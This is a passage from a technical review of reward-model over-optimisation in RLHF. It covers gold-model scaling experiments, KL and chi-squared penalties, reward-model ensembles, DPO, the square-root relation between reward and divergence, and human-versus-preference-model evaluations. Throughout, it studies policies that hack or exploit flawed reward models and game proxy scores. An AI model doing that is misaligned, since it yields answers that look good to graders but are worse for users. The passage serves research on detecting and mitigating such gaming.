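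Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, so a policy that relies on them can at best pick out the best of those responses. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of $N$ responses lies at most about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the average, a limit that grows very slowly with $N$. In the simplest case, where every response could answer every prompt, 140,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 5.0 standard deviations and 70,000 allow 4.9. By this estimate, Anthropic's researchers lost very little by halving their data.

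To test the idea, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy's highest achievable gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ both fitted almost perfectly, so the experiment shows that growth is slow much more clearly than it identifies the exact formula. They recommend letting the permitted KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, since going further only adds over-optimisation. They tested only best-of-*n* sampling and a calculation that approximates reinforcement learning, so the rule still needs a test with real policy training.

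Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that size mattered less than they had expected. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both, which suggests that the larger policy did not find the reward model's weaknesses much sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The larger policy performed better before training and gained less from it.

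Newer work has tested more than two sizes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions. A weak grading model set the reward by checking each answer against a list of criteria, and a separate panel of judges checked the grader. The panel judged the larger policies' answers to be better. However, as training went on, the panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that the grader newly credited, and this share grew at a similar rate for all three sizes.

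The evidence that larger size helps is somewhat stronger for models that work with images. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models hacked rewards less often, but the lowest rate it reported, for a 32-billion-parameter model with the better of two reward designs, was still 11.9%.

### The KL penalty

Gao and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with KL penalties of different strengths and found that, at a given divergence from the initial policy, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, so it acted like early stopping, which ends training before the gold score falls. The penalty also raised the *proxy* score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores.

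Anthropic's researchers used a penalty so small that it hardly mattered. On this evidence, a larger one would have limited the damage from over-optimisation without increasing the real quality achievable with the same preference model. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend strongly on the training settings.

### What a gold model reveals

A gold model can expose errors that a second preference model can't. If every proxy overrates long answers because none was trained on answers that are too long, the test PM will overrate them too, and the gap between the train and test PM scores will stay small. The gold model supplied the training labels, so its score for those answers counts as correct.

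The gold scores also show when quality falls, which narrows down the cause. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy whose score is true quality plus random noise. If quality and noise both follow bell curves of equal width, choosing responses with high proxy scores selects equally for both. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of quality, so quality never falls. The gold scores did fall, so the proxies must have had errors beyond this kind of noise. The researchers mostly attribute the fall to responses outside the range of the proxy's training data, where a rule like "longer is better" stops being true. The gap in Anthropic's split-data experiment could have come from ordinary noise alone.

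But the gold model is only a stand-in for people, and in one of the paper's examples it scored a wrong answer above the right one. The policy answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a small proxy was used to pick the best answer. The best of 10 was "A sponge", which is correct and got a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34, a good illustration of over-optimisation. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, which got a gold score of 0.55.

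In the simulation, the gold model's choices are correct by definition, so there is no labelling error. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. The gold-model curves measure only learning error, so total misspecification in a system like Anthropic's could be worse.

### Errors that reward models share

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several should make their individual mistakes harder to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with groups of five, using a set-up much like Gao and colleagues'. The five models were trained on the same data and differed only in random details, such as the order of the training examples. In some experiments, the researchers also flipped 25% of the labels, because human judges often disagree.

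The researchers tried several ways of combining the five scores. Averaging is the simplest, but a response that one model scores far too high can still get a high average. *Worst-case optimisation* uses the lowest score. *Uncertainty-weighted optimisation* subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, so a response scores lower when the models disagree. If four models give a response 2 points and the fifth gives it −1, the average is 1.4, the worst case is −1, and the uncertainty-weighted score is 0.68 when the multiple is 0.5.

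Coste and colleagues found that both cautious methods eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-*n* sampling across the whole range they tested, up to 12,500 responses. With noisy labels, final performance was up to about 75% better than with single reward models. In reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it completely also required a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which considerably reduced performance. The gains from ensembles added to those from larger reward models.

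*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the best-of-*n* set-up with single reward models. Reward hacking sometimes appeared even when all labels were correct, and it was stronger when some labels were wrong or the reward model had less data. In some cases the true reward fell from the start of sampling.

An ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members make. If all five models in an ensemble give a bad response 2 points, the average, the worst case and the uncertainty-weighted score are all 2. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) looked for such mistakes in reward models trained on real human choices, including Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random starting values and the sample of text used to train them. They then made five reward models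 from each language model.

All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when one was used to select the best of several responses, others built on the same language model also tended to overrate the selected response, while those built on a different language model scored it clearly lower. The difference persisted in larger reward models.

Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the train and test PMs in Bai and colleagues' 2022 experiment came from language models with the same pretraining data. This limits how much the PMs can differ, so the experiment may understate reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found a similar problem with their own judges. They detected less reward hacking with a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the other reward models than with PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on that data.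 A test PM has the same weakness, since it is trained on the same workers' choices about the same models' responses.

Ensembles of reward models built on different language models worked better than ensembles whose members shared one. On a summarisation task, a judge standing in for people preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 90% of the time when the ensemble used different language models, 87% when its members shared one, and 85% with a single reward model. But no ensemble removed reward hacking. When the researchers trained policies on Anthropic's helpfulness data, the share of answers in list form rose to about 50%, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members. In the human data, only about 8% of answers were lists, and people chose them no more often than they rejected them. In the summarisation task, the summaries doubled in length.

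Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They are less optimistic than Coste and colleagues, probably in part because their comparisons came from people, whose biases every reward model can learn.

### Training without a separate reward model

Some newer methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, making the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the starting model. The logarithm of this relative probability acts as a built-in score. With no separate score to exploit, one might hope that over-optimisation would disappear.

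In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. As the models moved further from their starting points, their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. When the limit on this movement was loose, many runs performed best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The researchers saw similar trends on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

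Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the *square root* of the divergence, the form of the best-of-*n* formula, fitted about as well. The data are therefore better evidence that the win rate rises and then falls than that it follows any particular curve.

The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' result on policy size. In DPO the policy and the built-in reward are the same model, so a larger policy also means a larger reward model.

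Online DPO keeps a separate judge to compare new pairs of responses from the policy during training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used it for creative writing, with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge and smaller judges trained on its choices. Some of the smaller judges gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. Training with larger verdict-only judges produced better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy, which again supports using a large reward model.

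The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories more often than the verdict-only judges did, but policies trained with reasoning judges were usually worse. When the judge and policy had 4 billion parameters each, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at 961 Elo points, based on the gold judge's choices. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 scored by a policy trained with the same kind of judge before that judge had any specialised training.

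This could mean that the reasoning judges are easier to exploit, but shared errors are again a possible explanation. Like the verdict-only judges, the gold judge gives verdicts without reasoning, and Raychev and colleagues trained it with the same method, while they trained the reasoning judges differently. The gold judge may simply favour policies trained against judges that resemble it. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

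## Why reward rose with the square root of divergence

In the split-data experiment, the scores from both preference models (PMs) rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence early in training. Bai and colleagues found a similar, roughly linear relationship for much of training in all their RLHF runs. The lines for policies of different sizes were also nearly parallel when the same PM trained and evaluated them all.

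A straight line on this plot means diminishing returns. If the first 4 nats of divergence raise the score by 1 point, the next point takes another 12 nats and the one after that another 20.

Bai and colleagues found the relation striking and thought it deserved further study. Later theory explains most of it using only the scores that a preference model gives to the starting model's responses, regardless of how good those responses really are.

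### Small changes to a policy

Bai and colleagues explained the square root by comparing how reward and divergence respond to a small change in the policy. Suppose a starting model gives one of two responses, each half the time, and the first earns 1 point more reward than the second. If training raises the first response's probability to 55%, the average reward rises by 0.05 and the divergence is 0.005 nats. At 60%, the gain doubles to 0.1, but the divergence quadruples to 0.02 nats.

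For small changes to the starting model, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, because its minimum, zero, is at the starting model and a smooth curve is flat at its minimum. There is no reason to expect the average score to be flat there, because nobody had optimised the starting model for it.

Bai and colleagues inferred from the straight lines that most of RLHF training involves only small changes of this kind. That inference looks doubtful, because a straight line doesn't require small changes. At 20 nats, a typical response is also hundreds of millions of times as likely under the policy as under the starting model, though the change does look small if it is spread over a response of 128 tokens, at about 0.16 nats per token.

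### Scores that follow a bell curve

Suppose the scores of the starting model's responses follow a bell curve with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Now multiply each response's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{tr}$, where $r$ is its score and $t$ sets the strength of the training. No other change to the probabilities gives a higher average score for the same divergence. The multiplication shifts the bell curve without changing its width. The new average is $\mu + t\sigma^2$, so the gain, $\Delta$, is $t\sigma^2$.

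To find the divergence, take the logarithm of the factor by which each response's probability changed. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, this is $t(r-\mu) - t^2\sigma^2/2$. The average of $r-\mu$ over the new policy's responses is $t\sigma^2$, so

$$D_{\text{KL}} = t^2\sigma^2 - \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2} = \frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Delta = \sigma\sqrt{2\,D_{\text{KL}}}$$

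The square-root relationship is exact at any distance from the starting model. A gain of $1\sigma$ requires a divergence of 0.5 nats, $2\sigma$ requires 2 nats and $4\sigma$ requires 8 nats, so doubling the gain always quadruples the divergence.

The formula may also explain why the lines were nearly parallel. Their slope depends only on $\sigma$, so policies of different sizes should have parallel lines if the scores of their starting models' responses have about the same spread. The slope partly reflects the units of the scores, though, since doubling every score would double the slope without changing any response. A small spread also slows training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* includes a proof that the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the policy, approaches zero as the variance of the reward does.

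Real training doesn't reach this ideal line. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that add divergence without affecting any score, for instance by using one synonym more often than another. If only a quarter of the divergence changes the scores, the gain is half the ideal. The line stays straight as long as that share stays constant. Gao and colleagues also found that, without a KL penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The square root of divergence therefore rises at a roughly steady rate during training, so plotting score against it looks much like plotting score against training time.

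### Checking the formula with best-of-*n*

Bai and colleagues noticed similar behaviour in earlier work on summarisation by Stiennon and colleagues, who had plotted the average reward of the top $k$ of $N$ samples against $\log(N/k)$. Bai's team suggested that RLHF might change a policy much as rejection sampling does.

Best-of-*n* sampling makes a good check because the formula given earlier supplies its divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, derives it by reducing the problem to random numbers with a known distribution. An equivalent way is to let $u$ be the share of the starting model's responses that score lower than a given response. For a random response, $u$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ responses falls below a given $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$. Its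 density is therefore $nu^{n-1}$, compared with 1 for a random response, and the divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ for the chosen response.

The next table applies this to the values of $n$ for which Bai and colleagues measured Elo scores, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

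| Responses drawn | KL divergence (nats) | Ideal gain, $\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}}$ | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13σ | 1.03σ |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92σ | 1.77σ |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.52σ | 2.34σ |

The expected gain is 91% to 93% of the ideal in each row, so best-of-*n* also gives a nearly straight line.

Bai and colleagues gave the divergence of best-of-64 as $\log 64$, or about 4.2 nats. That figure is correct for a policy that always picks from the top sixty-fourth of responses, but best-of-64 is less selective, because about 36% of the time none of the 64 samples is in that group. Using 4.2 nats would put the ideal gain at 2.88σ and make best-of-64 look less efficient than it is.

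Even 3.17 nats is an upper limit. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) showed that the formula, which many earlier papers had treated as exact, can overstate the divergence. If a model has only two possible responses, each equally likely, the divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however many samples it draws. The formula is nearly exact when no single response is very likely. Beirami and colleagues proved that the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely response. For best-of-64, the error is below 0.01 nats if no response has a probability above one in a million. Long answers are usually less likely than that, but a stock refusal might not be.

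### The line as an upper bound

One of Bai and colleagues' "bolder guesses" was that the straight line gives an upper bound on the reward a policy can earn at a given divergence. Mroueh proved a version of this. Whatever the training method, the gain in average score is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}}$, provided the starting model's scores are *sub-Gaussian*. This means that extreme scores are no more common than under a bell curve, or, formally, that for every $t$

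$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{t(r-\mu)}\right] \le \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

The proof is short. A standard inequality limits the average of any quantity $f$ under the policy to $D_{\text{KL}} + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^f]$. Setting $f = t(r-\mu)$, with $t$ positive, and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{D_{\text{KL}}}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This holds for every positive $t$, and the right-hand side is smallest when $t = \sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}}$.

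Scores with fixed upper and lower limits always satisfy the condition, but a preference model's scores have no such limits. With somewhat heavier tails, Mroueh's bound gains an extra term, $c\,D_{\text{KL}}$, where $c$ measures how heavy the tails are. If $\sigma = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, the bound at a divergence of 10 nats rises from 4.5 points to 9.5. A policy's reward could then rise well above the straight line, so the guess is right for light-tailed scores but not in general.

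The square root is older than RLHF. Aouad and colleagues trace it to a 2016 analysis by Russo and Zou of the bias that arises when people choose what to report after looking at their data. Their own 2026 theory applies the bound to *true* reward and adds the limit on data described earlier:

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D_{\text{KL}},\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The bound is the same whether or not the comparisons contain random errors. With 140,000 comparisons, the bound stops rising with divergence at 12.5 nats if $p = 1$ and at 7.9 nats if $p = 0.01$. These figures are best read as illustrations, because the theory treats the quality of each response as independent, whereas a real preference model learns about new responses from similar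 ones.

### What the line can predict

Bai and colleagues hoped to use the line to forecast large training runs. If policies of different sizes have parallel lines, they could predict a large policy's score at any divergence from its score before training and the slope measured in a small policy's training run.

Gao and colleagues' results suggest caution about extrapolating this trend. Their proxy scores curved at low divergence, then became closer to linear. For best-of-*n*, the scores looked linear, but a straight line fitted them poorly, and fits made at low divergence did not extrapolate well. The proxy scores were also harder to predict than the gold scores. Even a perfect forecast would give only the preference model's score.

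Bai and colleagues also suggested that the line could help with the question of whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or only concentrates it on some of the things it already does, which they called "subtle, perhaps ill-defined". The bell-curve case is evidence against the idea that training only concentrates the model while the line is straight. A gain of 6σ corresponds to a divergence of 18 nats and still lies exactly on the line, yet the starting model would reach the policy's new average score only about once in a billion tries. In practice, such a large improvement is hard to distinguish from a new skill.

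Finally, they hoped that more predictable training would make unexpected behaviour easier to spot. The bound offers one such test. Researchers can estimate $\sigma$ from the starting model's responses, and if a policy's gain rises above $\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}}$, some responses must have much higher scores than a bell curve would allow. But a policy that stays below the bound may still be exploiting errors.

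### Why a straight line says nothing about quality

The $\sigma$ in the formula is the standard deviation of the *scores*, and errors in the scores increase it. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both following bell curves with standard deviation $s$. The standard deviation of the scores is then $\sqrt{2}\,s$, and the average score rises by $2s\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$. True quality rises by only half as much, $s\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, as in Gao and colleagues' noise example.

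A preference model with no noise would have a shallower line, rising by $1.41s\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, but all of that gain would be real. The noisy model has a steeper line but trains a worse policy. In this example, calibration would halve the noisy model's scores so that they matched the true gain, but it would not improve the policy.

With other kinds of error, quality can fall while the line stays straight. Suppose a preference model scores answers only by length, and the score $z$ is how many standard deviations an answer's length is above the starting model's average. Let true quality be $z - z^2/4$, so longer answers are better up to a point and worse after it. If training raises the average score by $m$, average quality changes by $m - m^2/4$.

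| KL divergence (nats) | Gain in score | Change in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | +1 |
| 4.5 | 3 | +0.75 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 12.5 | 5 | −1.25 |

This score has a correlation of 0.94 with true quality among the starting model's responses, so the preference model would do very well on held-out comparisons. The score does not show that quality peaks at 2 nats or that the whole improvement is gone at 8 nats. In terms of $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the change in quality is $\sqrt{2}\,d - d^2/2$, which has the same form as the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to their best-of-*n* gold scores.

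Mroueh obtains a similar dip by assuming that the reward model increasingly overestimates quality as the policy moves away from its starting point. The limit on true reward is then the square-root bound minus a term that grows as training gets stronger.

### Whether limiting divergence protects the policy

In the length example, any limit below 8 nats leaves the policy better than it started. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a more general result, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. Even if a proxy can contain only a little information about the true reward, there is some proxy that makes a sufficiently restrained policy better than today's, although pursuing that proxy without restraint would be catastrophic. The theorem shows that a safe limit exists but doesn't help anyone find it.

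The penalty on divergence in Anthropic's study usually took less than 0.1 points off the reward, which was far too weak to limit how far the policies moved. If scores follow a bell curve with $\sigma = 1$, the reward minus a penalty of weight $\lambda$ peaks at $1/(2\lambda^2)$ nats, which is 500,000 nats for the study's value of 0.001. A peak at 8 nats would require a weight of 0.25. The length of training and the small size of each update therefore kept the policies fairly close to their starting point.

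Even a strong penalty can fail if the score's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high score at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, with no gain in true quality. For example, suppose the share of responses scoring above $x$ is $1/x^3$. If a policy gives a response scoring above a million once in every 100,000 answers, its average score rises by at least 10 points, with a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. If scores followed a bell curve with $\sigma = 1$, the same gain would require a divergence of 50 nats. Users would see no improvement, since almost all the answers would be the same as before.

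Kwa and colleagues then checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They used two open reward models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and one of the two to score 16,000 responses from a chat model. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, although one of the random-token tests was ambiguous. They also searched for unusually high-scoring token sequences. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would diverge by 13 nats to gain about 0.02 points. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so rarer and more extreme errors may exist.

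Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no maximum, then weakening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit. Gold scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality were related there.

They give an example of how much this matters. Quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Scores are exact for very good and very bad responses, but noisy for those within one standard deviation of the average. The noise averages zero at every level of quality, so the score looks fair. Yet nearly all the extremely high scores belong to ordinary responses that got lucky. As the required score rises, the average quality of the responses that reach it approaches 1 and never goes higher. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the ordinary responses the better ones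 need less luck.)

The weakness of KL divergence is that it averages the *logarithm* of how much likelier each response has become, so it hardly registers a rare response that has become vastly likelier. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue for a penalty based on the average of the ratio itself:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right] = 1 + 2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

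where $D_{\chi^2}$ is the chi-squared divergence. In the heavy-tailed example, $C$ is about 100 million, so this penalty would catch the change that the KL penalty missed.

$C$ also limits the reward model's average error on a new policy's responses. If its typical (root-mean-square) error on the starting model's responses is $\varepsilon$, its average error on the new policy's responses is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. For bell-curve scores under ideal training, $C$ equals $e^{2D_{\text{KL}}}$. A typical error of 0.1 points could therefore become an average error of 0.7 points at 2 nats and almost 300 points at 8 nats. These are worst cases, but they show that a modest-looking KL divergence guarantees little about the reward model's accuracy.

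Huang and colleagues built the idea into a variant of DPO that combines both penalties. If the largest possible reward is 10 times the penalty weight, a KL penalty alone lets a response become up to about 22,000 times more likely, whereas the combined penalty limits this to roughly 11 times. They proved that their method competes with any policy whose responses the comparison data covers well. The guarantee depends on the right penalty weight, and they note that it is unclear how to choose it from data. A policy held this close to its starting point may also miss good responses that the starting model rarely writes.

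Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use a related measure, the Rényi divergence, which at order 2 is $\log C$. They prove that limiting this divergence keeps the score bounded for a family of distributions that includes heavy-tailed ones. They describe the tails by a number $\theta$, which is 2 for a bell curve and below 1 for heavy tails, and show that the score of the best of $n$ responses grows at most like $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. This bound gives the familiar square root when $\theta = 2$ and allows growth like the square of $\log n$ when $\theta = 0.5$. In their experiments, which included artificially heavy-tailed rewards and deliberate attacks on the reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties kept proxy and gold scores closer together than a KL penalty did.

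How the policy reaches a given trade-off also matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) describes training in stages and resetting the reference point to the current policy after each one. In theory, $k$ stages lead to the same ideal policy as one stage with the penalty divided by $k$. In the experiments, the reward model's scores were similar, but true reward was significantly higher with the resets, a difference that the ideal end point alone can't explain.

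Improving the reward can also make the KL penalty unnecessary. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the penalty clearly helped policies trained with an ordinary reward model, but the policy did better without it when the reward model was fine-tuned to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason at length, also omits the penalty. Its reward comes from checking whether the final answer is correct, and its designers expected the policy to move far from the starting model anyway.

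## What people preferred compared with what the preference model predicted

Asking people to judge a policy's responses can reveal some errors in the preference model's score, whereas limiting the policy's divergence only guards against them. Bai and colleagues collected such judgments for two of their final 52-billion-parameter policies, one trained for helpfulness and harmlessness and the other for helpfulness alone. They saved snapshots of each policy at several points in training, had workers compare the snapshots' responses, and used the comparisons to calculate an Elo score for each snapshot.

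The researchers also scored each snapshot with the preference model (PM) and converted the scores to Elo. Both Elo scales measure only helpfulness and start from zero at the distilled model where training began. The policies improved significantly during training as judged by the workers' choices, but by much less than the PM predicted.

### Why the two could differ

This looks like over-optimisation, with the preference model's score rising faster than real quality. Bai and colleagues thought this was only part of the explanation and offered two others.

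The preference model's predictions and the workers' tests used different conversations. For the predictions, the researchers gave each snapshot conversations that other models had written and had it add a single response. In the workers' tests, two snapshots wrote the whole AI side between them, and each turn continued from whichever response the worker had chosen. A weak snapshot may well look better in the workers' tests, because it is continuing a conversation that a stronger one helped to write.

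Score differences may also not add up across a chain of comparisons. Suppose response A scores 2 points above B, and B scores 2 points above C. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will prefer A to B 88% of the time, B to C 88% of the time, and A to C 98% of the time. The last figure could easily be wrong even if the first two are right. For example, if workers click at random in 5% of comparisons, no response can win more than 97.5% of the time. Bai and colleagues expected the true gap between A and C to be smaller than 4 points. This matters more as training goes on, because later snapshots move further from the starting model.

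Finally, the preference model may mistakenly rate the policy's responses more highly than people do. Of the three causes, this is the one reward exploitation would produce.

### Separating the causes

To find out how much each cause mattered, the researchers calculated Elo scores in four ways.

| Measurement | Conversations | Basis of the Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive prediction | Held-out prompts | Average PM score |
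| Average score | Workers' tests | Average PM score |
| PM ranking | Workers' tests | The PM's pick in each pair |
| Workers' preferences | Workers' tests | The workers' pick in each pair |

Each row changes one thing from the row above, so the difference between neighbouring rows isolates the effect of that change. The same preference model produced both the naive prediction and the average score, so the drop between them comes from the change of conversations. Bai and colleagues called this large drop "surprisingly non-trivial".

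The PM ranking uses the same conversations as the average score but does not count the size of each gap in score. If the preference model ranked responses correctly and only exaggerated the gaps, the ranking should give a lower Elo score than the average does, but using the ranking made little difference. The remaining difference between the PM ranking and the workers' preferences comes from disagreement about which response is better.

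The preference model's scores improved much less in the workers' conversations than on the held-out prompts. That difference doesn't depend on the workers' judgments, so it weakens the case that exploitation explains the whole gap between predicted and actual preferences. But exploitation could still have contributed to the difference. The researchers trained the policies on prompts much like the held-out ones, so the policies may have learned tricks that earn undeserved reward mainly in conversations of that kind. Asking workers to judge the responses to the held-out prompts would have settled the question, but nobody did.

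Some of the remaining disagreement isn't error either, because the preference model always picks the higher-scoring response and people don't. Suppose the preference model is perfectly calibrated, and a late snapshot leads an early one by 2 points in three pairs out of four and trails by 2 points in the fourth. The late snapshot's average lead is 1 point, or 174 Elo. The preference model picks it in 75% of pairs, or 191 Elo. But people prefer the higher-scoring response only 88% of the time when the gap is 2 points, so they pick the late snapshot in 69% of comparisons, or 139 Elo. Both estimates from the preference model are close to each other but too high, even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

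A fairer test would average the model's predicted preference rates across pairs and compare that average with the workers' win rate. None of the four measurements does this, so it is still unclear how much of the remainder is exploitation. Some of it probably is, given that over-optimisation appeared in all of OpenAI's gold-model experiments later that year.

### Comparison with professional writers

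Bai and colleagues also compared their policies with human writers. They hired professional writers through Upwork, separately from the workers who supplied the comparisons, to write fairly ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. They then removed the last reply from each conversation and had each of the two final policies write 17 replies to replace it. The preference model ranked the replies, and the researchers kept the middle-ranked one from each policy to avoid selecting its best.

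Workers preferred the helpful and harmless model's reply to a human writer's 56% of the time, a lead of about 42 Elo points. They preferred the helpful-only model's reply to the writer's 51% of the time, a lead of about 7 points. If Elo differences were additive, the helpful and harmless model would lead the helpful-only model by about 35 points. But when workers compared the two models for helpfulness, they preferred the helpful-only one. Bai and colleagues think this is because the writers' prompts were unlike the workers' usual conversations. They drew the writers as a wide band on their Elo chart instead of a single line.

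The preference model typically scored the policies' replies higher than the writers', although workers saw little difference between them. This would happen if the policies were exploiting the preference model, and the researchers warned that it "may largely reflect overfitting of the RLHF policies to the PM". However, the preference model was trained on comparisons of text written by models, so it may also have underrated human writing. It can overrate unfamiliar text too, as it did when it gave a high score to the wrong, human-written answer about US elections.

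The result is weak evidence on whether the policies could replace a human assistant. The researchers called many of the writers' prompts "softball questions" and thought they could easily have come up with questions that people would answer better than the policies. When they asked the model whether five is greater than seven, its first answer was yes, and its answer after they objected was muddled.

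### Errors that workers and the preference model share

All these tests use the workers' choices as the correct answers, so they can't detect labelling errors. Finding those errors requires a standard other than the workers' preferences.

Anthropic's researchers, whose judgment is one standard of comparison, agreed with the workers only 63% of the time. The figure comes from about 320 comparisons, so it could be off by around five percentage points in either direction. The sample may also have been unusually hard, because the preference model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

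The 63% agreement rate between researchers and workers is low, but it may be fairly harmless. Suppose one response in each pair really is better, and researchers and workers each pick it 75% of the time, with independent mistakes. Both are right in 56% of cases and both are wrong in 6%, so they agree about 63% of the time. A preference model could still learn the right ranking, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons. The largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, which hints that this happened. But the agreement rate could also be 63% because workers share one idea of a helpful answer and researchers share another, and more comparisons would not fix that.

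At least some of the workers' mistakes were shared. For example, they liked answers containing links that a click would have shown to be dead. Other errors are much harder to spot. When a writer's prompt asked for the etymology of "gaol", the model traced it to the Old French "gaolie" and the Medieval Latin "gaolium", whereas the writer had given "gayole" and "gabiola". The answer reads well, and Bai and colleagues thought most readers would need a reference work to find its mistakes. They concluded that human feedback does not properly penalise errors this subtle, which is one reason they doubted that such feedback was the best way to train models to be honest.

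Anthropic released its comparisons as a public dataset called hh-rlhf, and other researchers have since tried to measure how unreliable the labels are. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of them are noisy, compared with less than 4% in HelpSteer, another dataset with human labels. If all of that 39% were random mistakes, a model that always identified the better response would match the recorded choice only 61% of the time, but preference models trained on the helpfulness comparisons match it about 72% of the time. Many of the suspect labels must therefore be either correct or wrong in a way that a model can predict. Predictable mistakes are more worrying than random ones because the policy can learn to exploit them.

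Random labeling mistakes are easier to correct than shared biases. *RLTHF* (2025) describes training a reward model on all the original hh-rlhf labels and then reversing the 25% that contradicted its predictions. Policies trained directly on the original labels beat their starting model 51.0% of the time, and those trained on the altered labels won 55.7% of the time. So the reward model apparently corrected more labels than it made wrong. But it can't correct a bias that most workers share, because it learns that bias from their labels.

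Some labels may not record a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people readily answer questions on which they have no real opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority judgment on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency had been pure noise, removing those annotators should have left the averages roughly unchanged.

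### Whether the data rewards agreeing with the user

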